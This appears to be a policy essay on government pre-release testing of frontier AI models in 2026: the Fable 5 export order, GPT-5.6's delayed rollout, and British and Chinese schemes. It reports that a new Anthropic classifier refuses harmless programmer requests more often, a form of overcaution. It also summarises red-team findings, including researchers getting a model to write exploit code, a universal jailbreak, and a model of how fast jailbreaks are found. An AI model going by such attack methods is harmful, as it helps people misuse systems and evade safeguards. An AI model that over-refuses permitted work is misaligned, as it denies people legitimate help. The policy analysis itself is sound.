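| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

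The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic responded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 removed very little risk. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but its claim is specific enough for others to check.

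Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic says CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and considered both versions extraordinarily strong. DW reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls after the company agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them proactively.

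The legal basis for the order was doubtful. American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that this theory is a poor fit for a chatbot, because the answers a foreign user might obtain don't exist yet. The Commerce Department could have tried to put the model itself on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for such models. Anthropic obeyed the order at once and the controls ended after 18 days, so courts had little time to consider the question.

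### A preview for about twenty companies

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. After it showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities, officials asked it to start with a smaller group. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that about 20 companies had access. OpenAI gave the government their names.

CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to a Thai news agency's summary of an Axios report (InfoQuest, 2026). *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reported on 8 July that the Commerce Department had cleared the wider release, which began the next day. The request therefore delayed public access by 13 days.

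OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, Fortune (2026) reported. But OpenAI said such a process shouldn't "become the long-term default", because it keeps good tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The company said GPT-5.6 was better than earlier models at biology and cybersecurity but did not reach the "critical" level of risk in its own safety rules, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 AI model family* (2026). Neither that statement nor OpenAI's announcement of the preview describes a fault that the extra tests found.

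### Whether this amounts to a licence

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. The order disclaims licensing, but ten days after it was issued, the government forced one company to withdraw its models. Two weeks later, a competitor, OpenAI, accepted a limited release and waited for clearance. Conner concludes that OpenAI's consent was voluntary in name only, because it had seen what could happen to a company that launched without the government's agreement.

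Approval regulation, as Carpenter and Ezell define it, requires a regulator that can demand tests and withhold permission. The order provides neither power. Export controls gave the government something close to the power to withhold permission, at least while no court had overturned them, and a company that fears being refused permission has good reason to accept testing. In that sense Conner is right. But two cases in one month don't establish that every developer must wait for clearance, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 without formal approval even though officials had tested it.

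The order's weak legal basis also limits the comparison. Another essay in Just Security points out that the order invokes no statute that could support a mandatory permit, and predicts that courts would quickly block one. A developer could still decide that a two-week delay is less of a burden than a lawsuit. If most developers make that choice, the government won't need the legal power to refuse permission.

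In June 2026, AI developers couldn't be sure which law applied to them, what evidence the government wanted or how to appeal, all of which a drug company knows when the FDA turns it down. Agencies finished the framework in early August, but the White House official who announced this didn't say how the government would measure hacking ability or report results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for Lawfare, lists some of the things outsiders couldn't establish, including which models the framework covers and who has been allowed to read it.

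### Testing without a veto in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models but isn't a regulator. It can't stop a release or force a developer to provide a model. Developers cooperate because its specialists may find weaknesses they missed, and perhaps because refusing would look bad.

In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. They examined the models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and published reports in which they warned that their time had been limited. Those reports gave outsiders more to assess than the announcement that the Commerce Department had cleared GPT-5.6.

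Because the institute has no veto, a developer has less reason to hide a problem from it than from an agency that could stop the launch. But the developer can also ignore what the institute finds. If a company released a model that the institute considered dangerous, British ministers would have to rely on persuasion or other laws.

### Approval of public chatbots in China

Since August 2023, China has required any company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The procedure is called a filing, but in practice the authorities must accept it before a company can launch a chatbot. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. The rules exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public.

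A 2024 technical standard sets numerical pass marks. The company must draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. The forbidden content includes discrimination, violations of privacy, and challenges to the political system.

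These pass marks test a chatbot's ordinary behaviour. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, which would be a very loose standard for dangerous help with weapons. But developers know what the test requires. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, points to China as a warning and argues that a government that can keep a developer from earning revenue can demand concessions, including control over what a model may say.

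| | United States since June 2026 | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the scheme covers | Models above a classified threshold | Advanced models whose developers agree | Public services that could influence opinion |
| Main risks tested | Hacking | Hacking, weapons and loss of human control | Forbidden content |
| Power to stop a release | None in the order, but export controls have served the purpose | None | Yes |
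| Published pass marks | No | No | Yes |

### What early access has changed

Few public accounts link a specific government test to a specific fix, and most come from the developers. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for users. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI had received early access but discovered the flaws in the released product. OpenAI also said that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering changes.

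Anthropic gave a similar account that month. American and British testers had attacked several versions of its classifiers, and one universal jailbreak led the company to redesign part of the system rather than block a single technique. This is the clearest example of what early access can achieve, because the testers could influence the design while the company was still working on it.

A fix that follows a specific report is better evidence that government involvement helps than the higher success rates of firms that took a regulator's advice. Strong firms may succeed with or without advice, whereas a developer that fixes a reported weakness can identify what it corrected and who found it. The developer might still have found the weakness itself a month later. Companies that let government testers examine their models also tend to have large safety teams already, so comparing their safety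 records with those of other companies would again involve a selection effect.

Fable 5 gives less support for early engagement. Testing before launch didn't prevent Amazon's report, and the documented fix came after release. Early engagement also didn't protect Anthropic from a sudden order, even though CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order. The FDA says it intends to stand by advice it gave before an application. Anthropic had no comparable promise, so it resembled the company in Henry and Ottaviani's model whose regulator can always ask for more.

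The 13-day delay of GPT-5.6 shows that officials can change a launch date, but no finding has been published, so outsiders cannot judge whether the delay made the model safer.

### Is 30 days enough?

Critics of short testing windows can point to the difficulty of finding rare weaknesses. Suppose that a universal jailbreak takes a skilled tester *m* hours to find on average, and that each hour of work has the same small chance of success. The chance of finding it in *h* hours is then:

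*1 − e^(−h/m)*

The table compares the window that some industry officials wanted with those in the order and the rejected draft. The figures are for a jailbreak that needs 2,000 hours on average and a team of ten people who each work eight hours a day, five days a week.

| Window | Hours of testing | Chance of finding the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 800 | 33% |
| 30 days | 1,680 | 57% |
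| 90 days | 5,120 | 92% |

After a public launch, 10,000 users who each spent an hour trying would together have a better than 99 percent chance of finding the jailbreak. That would be true even if the government had used all 90 days and found a different jailbreak, which the developer then fixed. The calculation is crude, since testers learn as they go and most users are less skilled, but it explains why a model can pass a serious test and still have a new jailbreak within days.

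A larger team can partly make up for a short testing period. Twenty testers would have an 81 percent chance of finding a jailbreak in 30 days, and AI systems that search for jailbreaks automatically could raise that chance further. Delaying release also does harm if the model would help people repair software before criminals attack it. A 30-day window is therefore defensible if testing continues after launch and the developer can respond quickly. Anthropic has promised to share information about significant jailbreaks with the government and let it test the new safeguards.

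A limited preview also allows more time before general release, but it provides weaker evidence than the staged permits for driverless cars. Waymo's test cars drove in the same kinds of traffic that its passengers later would. The 20 or so companies that first tried GPT-5.6 were vetted partners, so they could report bugs and useful defensive work but probably learned little about how criminals would misuse the model.

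### Secret rules and wide discretion

The test questions have to stay secret, like any held-out test set, and a detailed list of successful attacks would help criminals. Neither reason justifies hiding who decides, how long a review may take or what a developer can do if it disagrees. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that even the framework was unavailable.

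Without public criteria, it is hard to tell a safety decision from a favour or a punishment. The administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over military use of the company's models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that this history made it hard to tell whether safety motivated the June order. Bove (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, later wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a description too vague for another developer to base a test plan on.

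Defenders of discretion usually argue that officials may have to act on a new danger before anyone has written a rule for it. Many critics accept this. Conner would let a president restrict a model temporarily if the government disclosed the action and courts could review it, and perhaps if Congress could overrule it. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a clear statutory process. The White House, by contrast, said in a social media post that it was not overseeing AI models at all, because that would harm free speech and innovation, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Because the administration denies using the power, it avoids having to explain how it would limit it.

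### Who gets left out

American testers have an advantage over other governments' testers because most of the leading developers are American. The British institute tested Fable 5 before launch, and the day before Trump signed the order, the European Commission confirmed its own agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to PPC Land (2026). But an export order that covers every foreign national would also cover British and European officials. According to Conner, it is still an open question whether the new framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

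Some inequality in governments' early access is hard to avoid, since each additional group given a dangerous model might leak it. Developers also can't support dozens of separate tests in a month. Joint tests like those of 2024 would help, as would sharing results with governments that don't receive the model. Otherwise a country could find out about a weakness only after its hospitals and banks had started using the model.

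Smaller developers have a similar complaint. OpenAI could keep technical staff in Washington for the length of a review, and Anthropic has promised dedicated teams and computing power for government research. A twenty-person company couldn't match either. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that had read the framework were large, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A coalition from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

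Most small companies will probably never build a model powerful enough to qualify, but they can't check a classified threshold, and investors may not want to take the risk. Leaving out open-source developers is also a poor choice for safety. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off within hours, whereas a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can't take back copies people have downloaded. For those models, only a test before release leaves time to change the decision to publish.
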